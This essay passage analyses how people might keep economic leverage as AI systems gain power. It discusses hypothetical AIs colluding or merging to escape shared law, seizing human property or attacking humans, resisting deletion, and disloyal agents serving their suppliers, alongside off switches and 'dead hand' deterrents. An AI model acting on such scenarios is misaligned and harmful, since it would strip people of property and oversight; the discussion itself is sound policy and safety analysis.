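The provider's partners will punish a breach against humans only if they learn of it, take it as a sign of how the provider would treat them, and gain from responding. If fewer partners meet any one of these conditions, s falls. Suppose that nine in ten partners learn of the breach, four in five of those think it bears on them, and three in four of those find it worthwhile to stop trading with the provider. Then s is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54, which is just enough in the example. If only one in four thinks the breach bears on them, s falls to 0.17, and the provider profits from breaking any promise when the breach gains it more than about 3.2.

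Seeing the breach may be the easiest condition to meet, because AIs can pass on news much faster than eleventh-century ships could. But the cut appears only in Ana's account, and the provider will have its own version of events, so somebody has to let her file a complaint and then judge it fairly.

Ana may also be afraid to complain. Wolitzky describes how eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 gave bad ratings to buyers who had rated them badly, until eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers. Ana has more to fear than a bad rating, because the company she would be accusing also gives her medical advice.

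A cheat can also come back under another name. Online markets can discourage this by giving every newcomer poor terms for a while, so that starting over puts cheats at a disadvantage. An AI provider might replace a disgraced model with a new one, and its partners would then need to know who was behind the new model.

The condition that partners must read the breach as a sign of how the provider would treat them is harder to meet, because a provider could be known to be scrupulous with AIs but careless with humans. Human reputations already work this way to some extent, in that lenders don't refuse a butcher a loan because of how he treats pigs.

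Wolitzky discusses two studies showing that sanctions can stop at the edge of a group among humans who live side by side. School committees in ethnically mixed parts of western Kenya put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees than committees in less mixed areas did. In an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, people choosing how much money to share with someone else favoured their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who they were. The researchers took this to mean that they feared punishment from their own group.

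Today's AI companies can also keep separate reputations with businesses and households, for instance by offering businesses a better contract. But the managers who buy AI for a business have private accounts too, and might draw conclusions from how the provider treats those. In an economy run by AIs, the buyers for businesses might not also be household customers.

The best reply is that AIs may find it hard to draw a line between humans and themselves. AIs will differ greatly in ability, and a model that is powerful now may be weak compared with its successors. If it sees a provider cheat somebody who can't retaliate, it learns something about how the provider might treat it later. This helps Ana only if the AI cares what happens to it after it falls behind and expects its position to resemble hers. If AIs have firm agreements among themselves that cover obsolete models, it has little reason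 to worry about being treated as she was.

People could be worse off if AIs knew more about one another. A merchant who cheats a stranger frightens other merchants because they have to guess at his character from what he does. If AIs could inspect each other's code, a partner might see that the provider keeps every promise to AIs but only some promises to humans. A breach against humans would then give the partner no reason to fear being cheated itself.

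Whether partners gain from responding to a breach depends partly on what everybody else does. In Greif's model, a cheat is a bad agent to hire because other merchants won't hire him. If most AIs shunned a provider that had cheated humans, it would have less to lose by cheating again, so each AI would be wise to avoid it. If most AIs kept trading with it, it would still have a good name among AIs to protect, so it would be a safe partner. Either custom could sustain itself once established. Game theory doesn't determine which one AIs would adopt, so the customs people set up while AIs still depend on them could matter a lot.

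### The case for many competing AIs

*Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, argues for a world of many AIs that check one another. It recommends against trying to build a single superintelligent AI with the right goals, because people have never agreed on what those goals are. Civilisation already gets useful work out of people and institutions with conflicting aims. On this view, an AI that wants more resources is no great danger if it can get them only by trading with others who are free to refuse.

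The chapter's model is the US Constitution, whose framers did not trust officials to be good and so gave different institutions the power to obstruct one another. AIs could check one another in the same way. An AI that is small compared with the rest has an interest in keeping the rules, because it relies on them in dealing with everyone else. The chapter also argues that a plan for one all-powerful AI would be dangerous even before it succeeded, because rival states might attack to prevent it.

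Such a world would have a high v in the condition for keeping promises, because no AI could prosper without the others. The argument requires computer security good enough to stop AIs from simply taking what they want. It also requires that no AI, or group of AIs acting together, comes close to the size of all the rest. The authors accept this and warn that the voluntary order could break down if one participant grew that large.

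If both assumptions hold, AIs are protected from one another, but people share that protection only if the rules AIs enforce treat stealing from a human as theft.

### If AIs can act as one

Competition also fails to protect people if the competitors can easily reach agreements with each other. Wei Dai, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that AIs may be able to merge by combining their utility functions, which score possible outcomes. Two AIs would replace themselves with one that pursues a mixture of their goals. They would then not need reputations or courts to trust each other, and Dai concludes that they would have no reason to keep a shared law that could also protect humans.

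AIs wouldn't have to merge completely for this to matter. In the example above, the provider gains 10 by cheating people. It could offer its partners 4 of that to keep trading with it. They would gain 4 and keep their trade, whereas a boycott would bring them only losses. They would refuse if they thought they might be cheated next, but AIs that can make binding agreements could agree in advance not to cheat each other.

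Such agreements can make war unnecessary, for example. Suppose two countries both know that the first would win a war with probability 0.9, and that fighting would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with the first country winning on nine of the ten numbers, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. AIs that could bind themselves to accept it would never need to fight, so people could not rely on conflict between them.

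Sceptics reply that current AIs can't merge and that the ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually. AIs would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, which can be hard even for parties who trust each other. These are good reasons to expect a period in which AIs are still separate enough to punish one another, but weaker reasons to expect that period to last. Copies of a single model may behave almost as one party from the start, so a market with millions of AIs might contain only a handful of independent ones. Experiments can test whether today's AI agents punish cheats or collude with them.

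A merger need not be bad for people if one of the AIs cares about human welfare and has something to bargain with, because the combined AI should then care about it to some degree too. People would have no leverage of their own, so they would depend on that AI's goodwill and bargaining power. Dai also suggests that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that doesn't, so it might lose out to less obedient rivals. The AIs that accept human control seem the most likely to take people's side.

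### Orangutans

One critic of the Foresight chapter points out that voluntary cooperation has been great for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans can do some things better than people can, but this hasn't given them a place in the human economy. Humans compete with one another, limit one another's power and enforce contracts, yet orangutans still lose their forests. A company that clears a forest for palm oil gives its bank no reason to doubt that it will repay its loan on time.

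The chapter attributes the cruel treatment of animals to the lack of any arrangement for voluntary dealings between species. People have an advantage over animals because they are building the other party and can set the boundaries before it becomes powerful. Unlike orangutans, they can also sign contracts, bring complaints and explain what they want, so they could take part in something like the law merchant's court. This reply depends on people setting those boundaries in time, and on AIs continuing to respect them after people can no longer enforce them.

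The chapter also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by specialising and trading for the rest. The principle is sound, but it shows only that trading is better than not trading. An AI might gain more by taking Ana's land than by trading with her. Comparative advantage protects her only if something else already makes taking the land worse for the AI than trading.

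Voluntary trade could go badly for people even without theft. Humans make predictable mistakes, and an AI that understood them well enough could get Ana to agree to terms that ruin her. The critic argues that anyone who could reliably tell which trades are good for people would already have solved the main part of the problem of giving AIs human values, which the Foresight plan was supposed to make unnecessary. An advocate AI might help her avoid bad deals if it could recognise them and was on her side.

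The comparison with orangutans offers people some hope, since some shoppers avoid palm oil because they care about the animals. But those shoppers aren't acting out of fear that a palm-oil company will take their own homes. The pessimists need to assume that AIs will be able to tell human victims from AI victims as easily as shoppers tell orangutans from people, and that few AIs will care about the humans.

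## Theory: what people might still own, and who would respect it

If other AIs won't punish a provider for cheating Ana, she may still own assets that the provider wants. An asset gives its owner leverage if withholding it would hurt the provider and the provider can neither replace it nor take it. Most of the arguments here concern an AI-run economy, though some of the assets already matter to today's companies.

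### Shares and other capital

The researcher Tom Davidson thinks people who fear economic disempowerment overlook capital. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that some will still own companies, machines and buildings, and that AI can invest the income for them. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AIs do earn wages, copying them is so cheap that competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them. If their pay stays well above that, people can tax it at more than 50%.

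Few people would own much of this capital. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Until now capital has needed workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that can use the extra hammers would remove this limit on inequality. Nearly all income would then go to owners of capital, mostly to people who were already rich when full automation arrived and who kept saving.

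About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half have about half their wealth in property, usually their own home. A cheap house is useless for making chips, robots or energy, and Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich will want any of the million or so family homes around Kansas City. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all the income. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. They suggest the coefficient might settle at 0.95 after full automation, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same returns.

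Davidson agrees that economic power would become much more concentrated, but he argues that some humans would keep it. That would do little for Ana if she owns only her house.

Shares also give less leverage than they seem to. If Ana sold shares in her provider, somebody else would buy them and the company would have as much money as before. Investors hurt a company by refusing it new money, but this only works if the provider can't pay for its next data centre out of profits.

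Capital also wears out. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who moves all new investment to one of them. At an interest rate of 5%, that country has twice as much capital as the other after about a decade, and at 100%, this takes a year. They are worried about tax havens, but the same arithmetic applies to people who own existing robot factories while AIs build new ones.

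### A claim that someone must enforce

Some replies to Trammell and Patel stayed within economics. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) addressed their claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objected to their essay's assumptions that people will remain the main owners of capital, that they can still control their investments when AIs outthink them, and that somebody will respect their property at any scale, up to whole galaxies. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared such ownership claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

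A share is a claim on a company, and it is worth something only if the company honours it or a court can make it do so. The provider can take the value of Ana's shares without confiscating them. If it doubles the number of shares and gives all the new ones to its managers, she keeps all her shares but owns half as much of the company. Company law restricts this, but she would need a court to enforce it.

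People can also lose control of assets they still legally own. Davidson doubts that competition would make AIs the owners of capital, because a person can let her AI invest for her without supervision. But she then has little protection if the AI stops serving her. Davidson can accept this risk because he is mostly discussing AIs that do what their owners want, and he treats sabotage by misaligned AIs as a separate problem. Even with obedient AIs, though, some owners could lack control, because a company's directors can instruct the AIs that run it but a small shareholder can't.

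Davidson also describes how his view might turn out wrong. People might come to feel that AIs deserve resources for their own projects, even projects with no value to anyone, and resent those who warned against this. Careful investors would keep their shares but own less and less of the economy. Zvi expects a similar result if the law lets AIs own property, because AIs would be the best investors and end up with nearly all the capital, even if everyone respected people's property rights.

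### Land, energy, chips and data

Land seems to give people little leverage over a provider for now, although it has the advantage over shares that nobody can make much more of it. Natural resources of all kinds earn only about 5% of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel, and the price of a median US house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A provider that can't have one site will build on another. Natural resources' share of income could approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, but that may be a long way off, and landowners would have to keep their titles until then. Land also can't be moved out of reach of someone who wants to take it.

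Energy may matter sooner. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of the oil there, so a government with a cheap supply can already bargain over terms. But Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people need energy to live. An AI short of energy would be competing with them for it and have a strong reason to seize the world's power production. A shortage therefore raises both the price of what people own and the gain from seizing it.

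Chips are different because people can live without them. An AI needs computing power whatever its goals are, and humans currently own all the computers, so withholding chips would hurt it immediately and keep hurting it until AIs could make their own. But the owners are mostly companies, and Ana's provider may well own the data centre that holds her records. As in Mohseni's model, the few who control the supply have the leverage.

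People also supply data. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, names two main sources of data for advanced AI: text that internet users have written, and training examples bought from specialist firms. Users can't withdraw text that a company has already copied. They could stop supplying new material, and Assadi notes that an AI can't replace all of it by reasoning alone. An AI can discover new facts about chess that way, but not about geography. This protects people who supply new observations until AIs have enough sensors and robots to collect their own. Ana's medical history is useful to her provider, but so are the histories of millions of other people, and the provider would lose little if she stopped supplying hers.

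### Votes, vetoes and off switches

A vote counts the same whatever the voter earns. Trammell and Patel think that full automation would make redistribution easier for as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their income to encourage hard work. But capital can leave. Robot factories that don't need local workers could move to almost any country, and perhaps to international waters or outer space. Similarly, a town's refusal of planning permission for a data centre hurts the provider only if other towns are worse places to build.

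Political rights also depend on officials, human or AI, carrying out the result of a vote. A comment on *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on Patel's website, suggests that groups have rarely if ever kept political power after losing all their economic power, and mentions the European aristocracy. Trammell and Patel concede that a ruling elite with a robot army would not need popular support to put down a revolution.

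People who physically control a data centre's supplies, such as electricity, can hurt its owner by cutting them off, with or without the support of officials or the law. Trammell and Patel argue that people may have power because production needs them or because they can destroy things, and that they can lose one kind of power and keep the other. They compare such a loss to the end of physical work, after which people had to go to the gym to stay fit. Societies might likewise have to preserve ordinary people's power on purpose.

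Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked humanity. AIs would lose a lot, and people would lose less because most everyday computing runs on other hardware. Salib and Goldstein also argue that even an unreliable off switch is useful, because it makes attacking people riskier for AIs.

This kind of leverage has serious problems. People would have to guard the switch without relying on the AIs it is supposed to deter. If the power to destroy is widespread, someone may use it for blackmail. In Trammell and Patel's example, a worker threatens to release a virus unless he receives $100,000 a year. Zvi expects humans' capacity for violence to become negligible compared with that of AIs anyway. A dead hand is also too destructive to be a credible threat in Ana's case, because her provider knows that nobody will wreck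 the world's chip supply to get back a third of her monthly payment.

### Law that AIs need for themselves

AIs might respect human property without being forced to if they needed the same law to protect their own. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she cares more about whether the locals will steal her savings than about whether they share her values. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to people.

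*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* raises the objection that AIs that wanted people to be happy would be far better for us than AIs that only traded with us. That is surely right, but law is meant to help if nobody manages to build such AIs.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asks why short people don't rise up and kill all the tall people. They might win, but blond people might be the next victims, and nobody knows where the killing would end. Short people also have tall friends, and Hanson notes that violence is more common between groups that live apart.

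Katja Grace, an AI researcher, worked out the reasoning in more detail in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone a smaller group tries to rob. Somebody who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority before word gets out, and each person he approaches has a reason to report him. Even if he could recruit safely, many would hesitate, because a successful robbery makes the next one easier to organise and they might be its victims. These reasons don't depend on kindness, so they could apply to AIs too.

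An AI could be worse off after a seizure even if it trusted everyone who took part, because other AIs would now know that a majority can take a minority's property and get away with it. This effect goes beyond AIs avoiding a provider with a bad reputation.

Assadi argues that this would protect people even if AIs had no use for their work. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he says that humans could be pure rentiers, people who live entirely on what they own, because taking their property might disrupt capital markets in general. In his example, the other 49 states could amend the constitution, take Alaska's wealth, about a trillion dollars outside federal property, and easily win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that property everywhere would become insecure. Alaskans also have senators, and friends and relatives in the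 other states, so the example doesn't show that this concern would be enough by itself.

Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined, since it wouldn't need a property system. It also fails if AIs can coordinate so well that they don't need property law to settle who gets what, as they might if they could merge as Wei Dai describes. Assadi thinks both are unlikely. In a post last edited in January 2026, he gave a 5–10% chance that AI software would improve itself explosively, and he doubts that AIs could verify one another's promises by exchanging code, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. A third possibility is a rule that gives property rights only to AIs.

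### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein offer a different reason for AIs to leave people alone, which is that AIs gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. They start with AIs about as capable as humans, whose goals conflict with ours. Under current law an AI is property, so its owner may delete it, retrain it or make it work all the time. The AI therefore has a reason to try to disempower humans permanently before they can act against it, and people who expect this have a reason to do the same to the AI first.

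| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An AI that attacks gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans are peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. The amounts are invented, and only the order of the payoffs matters.

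Laws against mistreating AIs wouldn't reliably solve this. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a ban on deleting AIs raises an AI's payoff from working for humans who exploit it to 1,500, compared with 1,000 from rebelling. That keeps the peace only while the exploitation continues. If humans left the AI to its own projects instead, it would gain by attacking them. Slightly different payoffs would also undo the result.

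They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An agreement not to fight would still be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. If each deal earns each side 3, and they can keep making deals indefinitely, each side will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 deals, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

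The calculation gives future gains the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just mean more deals, but if the parties are impatient enough, no number of deals would make trade worth more than attacking. With a discount factor d per deal, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If the parties make one deal a day and can earn the 100% annual interest that Trammell and Patel consider, all future deals are worth about 1,580 today, which is less than the gain from attacking. Trade could still be worth more if the gains from it grew along with the economy.

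Each side must also expect the other to keep the peace. With trade worth 5,001, an AI should attack if it thinks there is even a 0.1% chance that humans are about to, but with trade worth 6,000, it can tolerate a risk of up to 50%. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack is still possible, and they hope that granting the rights would signal that humans meant to cooperate.

The biggest limit Salib and Goldstein admit is that people must have something to sell. People can trade land or machines only until AIs have bought what they want, so for trade to last, human work has to stay valuable. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and that is better than people at everything. If computing time is scarce, it might still pay people to maintain its servers, because every hour its chips spend controlling repair robots is an hour not spent finding primes. But if energy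 is scarce, feeding a human technician uses energy the AI needs, and it does better to take the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein also say that rights make no difference to an AI so strong that it can attack without risk or has no use for help.

Their game has one player for all AIs and one for all humans. It can therefore work even if AIs act as a bloc, which would defeat Hanson's and Assadi's argument. Unlike that argument, though, it depends on AIs wanting human labour. Having one player for all humans also obscures the differences between people. An AI that wants technicians for its servers has a reason to keep the technicians, but that reason doesn't extend to Ana, who was a bookkeeper.

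### When would seizure pay?

A simple comparison brings the two arguments together. Suppose that AIs could take everything people own without a fight. Let h be the human share of all wealth. After the seizure AIs would own the whole of it, minus the damage to the property system, D. Seizure therefore pays when

h > D

The damage is uncertain, so D is the chance that the seizure causes a wider breakdown in property rights, multiplied by the share of all wealth the breakdown would destroy. The numbers in the next two cases are illustrative.

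In the first case, people own 5% of all wealth, and the law doesn't distinguish between human and AI owners. Some people have merged their businesses with AIs, and some AIs are weaker than the people they work with. If a majority seized the humans' property, nobody could be sure which group would be next. Suppose the chance of a breakdown is 30% and a breakdown would destroy 40% of all wealth. Then the expected loss, D, is 12% of all wealth, more than twice the 5% that AIs would gain.

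In the second case, people still own 5%, but AIs have a rule that only AIs can hold property. Seizing human wealth follows that rule, so it gives an AI owner much less reason to fear for its own wealth. Grace explains that an obvious boundary makes a robbery look like a special case. The boundary also makes the robbery easier to organise, because each AI expects the others to side with it. If the chance of a breakdown falls to 5%, D falls to 2%, and AIs gain 3% of all wealth. Zvi expects something like this to happen if people don't lose their wealth fast enough by other means.

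Salib and Goldstein's argument adds T, the value to AIs of future trade with people, so that seizure pays only when h > D + T. In the second case, if that trade were worth 4% of all wealth, AIs would lose 6% to gain 5%, so they would leave people alone. Once human work lost its value, T would fall to zero and seizure would pay again. A credible threat to destroy 4% of all wealth would deter seizure as much as the trade would, without depending on demand for human labour.

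The comparison also shows a conflict between Davidson's expectation that people will own most of the wealth and the hope that shared law will protect it. If people owned 90% of the wealth, AIs would gain by seizing it unless they expected the breakdown to destroy more than 90% of everything. Shared law restrains AIs only if they have a lot of property to lose, which is why Assadi wants AIs to own some. People who owned just 1% would be safe even in the second case, and in a rich enough economy they might live well on it, but they would have little to bargain with.

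Grace concludes that people should avoid any clear dividing line between humans and AIs. She wants the same law to apply to everyone, and would welcome a wide range of robots and human–robot combinations, along with trade and friendships between the two groups. Assadi adds that denying AIs rights would itself make "AIs against humans" an obvious way to take sides. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and would deny them broad rights to privacy and to copy themselves. There are good safety reasons for these rules, but they would write into law the kind of line Grace wants to avoid.

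AIs also don't have to take everything at once. Grace concedes that a majority can quietly steal from a minority under the guise of justice. A special tax on human-owned accounts, or a fee that only humans have to pay, would bring in less than outright seizure but would alarm other owners much less. Property systems already survive heavy taxes, and Trammell and Patel recommend a steep one on capital. Ana's provider cut her payment by a third without giving any AI reason to think its own property was less secure.

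## The proposal to give everyone an AI advocate

Ana's provider has lawyers and an AI that reads complaints, while Ana has no one to represent her. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes giving everyone an AI advocate, a personal agent that learns what its principal (the person it acts for) wants and bargains with other people's agents to get it. Ana's advocate would know that she tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, and that she would share a car to work if the detour took less than ten minutes. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. His essay assumes working markets and courts, so it fits today's companies better than an economy run by AIs.

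### What it costs to make a deal

The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Usually it isn't, because the neighbours have to find one another, agree on terms, write them down and check that everybody complies. Economists call these burdens transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues think AI agents could do most of this work at very little cost.

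Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents form a coalition the moment a factory proposes to pollute more. As an invented example, suppose the factory would save 150,000 dollars a year by burning dirtier fuel, and the smoke would do 20 dollars' worth of harm to each resident, or 200,000 dollars in total. If the factory has the right to burn what it likes, the residents could each pay it 17 dollars a year not to switch. The factory would be 20,000 dollars better off and each resident 3 dollars better off. But if organising costs each resident 10 dollars' worth of time, nobody does it, and the smoke does 50,000 dollars more harm than the fuel saves. If agents can organise everyone for 50 cents each, the deal is worth making.

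If the residents are entitled to clean air, the factory has to buy their consent. It can afford at most 15 dollars each and they want 20, so the air stays clean and they pay nothing. The smoke stops whichever side starts with the right, but the residents are 170,000 dollars a year better off if they start with it. Krier accepts that agents can't decide who should start with which right, and leaves that to politics. Ana already has a right, but if nobody enforces it, she has to bargain as though she had none, like residents who must pay the factory to stop the smoke.

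One stubborn member can also block a group's deal. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, Krier proposes that each homeowner privately enter the lowest price she would accept, and that software turn the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it price. He says nobody would gain by overstating her price. That seems wrong if everyone has to consent, because the most demanding homeowner then sets the price. He also suggests taxing people on the value they claim for their property, which would at least make overstating it expensive.

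Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, expect agents to be unusually patient bargainers. An agent could start haggling over a summer rental eighteen months ahead and keep dozens of negotiations going at once. It would also be harder to lure into a bad phone contract. But they leave open who would gain. An agent could reveal its user's reservation value, the worst terms she would accept, to sellers, and companies may respond to clever agents by making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to make sellers charge similar prices for the same thing, but that largely didn't happen.

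ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, is already paying for some of the technology that AI advocates would need. Its *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million and plans a physical test site where AI agents will run businesses in a small economy. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes agents as people's "faithful representatives". Such agents would need to share the aims of the people they represent, be capable enough for the task, and deal safely with agents they have no reason to trust. ARIA is working on the third requirement, using cryptography and secure hardware, and believes it can make progress even if the agents are stupid or misaligned. It leaves the other two to the AI industry, so the companies selling the agents would largely determine how faithful they are.

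### What an advocate changes in the game

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) expect agents to challenge unfair charges, make switching easier, and find people with the same grievance so that they can complain or leave together. These abilities affect different terms in Clark and colleagues' game.

Suppose a provider adds an unlawful charge of 2 dollars a month to 10,000 accounts. Each customer loses 24 dollars a year, which the game scales to 1. Complaining would take a couple of evenings, which each customer values at 60 dollars, so the cost of complaining, c, is 60/24, or 2.5, and nobody complains. An agent that complains for 60 cents lowers c to 0.025.

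The provider can still ignore the complaints if it knows nobody will leave. Suppose a rival's service is just as good and costs 1 dollar a month more than the provider's old price. With the charge added, a customer would save 12 dollars a year by switching, but moving her files would take 36 dollars' worth of effort. E is then (12 − 36)/24, or −1. If her agent can move the files for 2.40 dollars, E rises to 0.4 and she has a credible exit.

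Each account earns the provider 240 dollars a year apart from the charge, so L is 240/24, or 10, and the provider drops the charge. The provider already needed these customers before they had agents, but it could cheat them because complaining and leaving were too much trouble.

Ana's case is different because her L is only 0.17. An advocate could reduce her c to almost nothing and find her a good alternative to move to. That would leave her better off, but the provider would still ignore her and she wouldn't get her money back. Because L falls as the provider takes more, advocates should work best against small, widespread cheating and worst against the large breaches that people have most reason to fear.

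Pooling people's threats can raise both P and L. A lawsuit that costs 100,000 dollars makes no sense for one customer who has lost 24 dollars, but 10,000 customers could pay 10 dollars each, and the provider would then be more likely to face a penalty. To raise L enough, each cheated customer, including Ana, would need more than five customers who haven't been cheated to threaten to leave too. Those allies would have to be willing to give up a service that treats them well, perhaps by letting their agents commit them in advance. If the provider earns nothing from households, as might happen in an AI-run economy, pooling threats to leave doesn't raise L.

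Making complaints nearly effortless also has a drawback. Shahidi and colleagues warn that if AI writes a tailored cover letter for every job, employers may receive so many applications that they find it harder to choose well. Similarly, agents that complain about everything could make serious grievances harder to notice. This would weaken the kind of voice that Schoppa hopes will work for trapped people, because a ruler learns more from a protest that takes some effort to join.

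### The provider's agent may be better

If Ana gets an advocate, her provider and the town office will have agents too, and can spend far more on computing power. Suing a large company is already an uneven contest, but both sides currently rely on human intelligence. A company's legal strategy can be only about as clever as the best person working on it, and an outsider sometimes does better. An advocate running on a cheap model may have much less chance against the most expensive model running at full power.

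Companies could also gain more than their customers in coordination. Departments staffed by people lose information and pursue conflicting goals, and AI systems designed to work together could largely avoid both problems. The agents of 10,000 customers would still serve people who want different things.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues point out in *Agentic Inequality* (2025) that a rich user can also run more agents and so try many approaches to a problem at once, although adding near-identical agents soon brings little benefit. They expect people with few other resources to depend most on their agents, which leaves them most exposed when an agent is bad or the service fails.

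Krier thinks that agents will become so cheap that these differences won't matter much, and observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But unlike phones, agents would have to outperform each other. Shahidi and colleagues write that if agents do better with more computing power, their price could rise with the stakes, but that at some point extra power should add little.

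How much this matters probably depends on the dispute. A competent agent can spot an unlawful 2-dollar charge, and a cleverer opposing agent can't make the charge lawful. In a long lawsuit, or a negotiation with no obvious right answer, the weaker agent could lose badly, and Pattison and colleagues cite early experiments in which it did. But Ana now faces the provider's lawyers without any help, so even a mediocre advocate could be a real improvement. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates for people, among several measures against disempowerment.

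Krier would guarantee everyone access to at least a basic agent. Governments or charities could supply these agents, much as courts supply public defenders, or hand out vouchers and computing credits. Sharp and colleagues discuss a stronger version called "universal basic agency", which treats access to a good enough agent as a requirement of justice. Both would help people who would otherwise have no advocate, but the provider could still buy a better one. Pattison and colleagues mention a proposal that would address this gap by having agents deal only with others of similar ability. The provider would then have to leave its best agent out of the negotiation, which it seems to have little reason to do unless the law requires it.

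### Whose side is the advocate on?

If Ana's advocate ran on her provider's own AI, the provider might be able to read the advocate's notes, including the worst deal she would accept. It could also tell the advocate to be conciliatory, or it could give less computing power to complaints against itself.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect most agents to serve the companies that supply them unless somebody deliberately builds alternatives. Shahidi and colleagues call a platform's own agent a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes a bowling alley rents out, and contrast it with one that users bring themselves. A bowling-shoe agent is convenient and works smoothly with the platform, but may steer users towards whatever profits its owner. Kapoor and colleagues add that an assistant that has spent years learning about someone is very hard to replace.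 An advocate could therefore raise E against every other company but lower it against its own supplier.

Users may find it hard to tell whose interests an assistant is serving. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions from OpenAI's and Google's AI products. When recommending products, ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. These figures don't show that either company favoured advertisers, but both are turning to advertising for income, and a recommendation phrased as a friend's opinion doesn't tell the user about that commercial interest.

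Doctors and lawyers have a legal duty of loyalty, which means they must put the patient's or client's interests before their own. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that this duty doesn't extend to chatbots. If it did, a chatbot would have to disclose a conflict of interest, and might decline to answer if the conflict was serious enough. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the duty to the company that develops the assistant. Agency law already has a principle of loyalty for human agents that could carry over to AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a platform would violate this principle if it secretly told its shopping agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charged more.

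Disclosure alone may do little. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, expect companies to bury warnings in terms that nobody reads, or to show so many that people ignore them. They would rather remove the conflict by having companies earn money from people using an assistant, not from what it does. A flat subscription meets this standard, unlike a sales commission. Ana's provider could meet it and still have a conflict, because the provider saves money if her advocate loses, however she pays for the advocate.

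Krier expects competition to deal with disloyal agents, since users who can switch easily will abandon them. Aguirre and colleagues doubt that market pressure would be enough, because consumers have often chosen speed and low prices over privacy and transparency. For competition to work, users also have to notice the disloyalty. If Ana's advocate tells her that half her money is the best she can hope for, she has no easy way to check.

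In the United States, the discussion draft of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would impose a legal duty of loyalty on AI agents. An agent could not benefit itself at its user's expense or use her data for advertising, and it would have to keep records that she could inspect. No contract could waive these duties. The Federal Trade Commission would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. Online services with more than 50 million US customers, including AI services, would have to give users' agents access, which some companies are now resisting in court. Warner introduced the bill in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't specify who pays when an agent misunderstands its instructions or a seller tricks it into a bad purchase.

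A duty of loyalty would be easier to trust if the advocate didn't depend on the provider. Kapoor and colleagues want advocates to run on people's own machines or in an encrypted private cloud, using models that no platform owns. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would make this easier, but Sharp and colleagues note that users would still need computing power and technical skill. If Ana rented the computing power from her provider, encryption might stop the provider from reading her advocate's notes, but the provider could still switch the advocate off.

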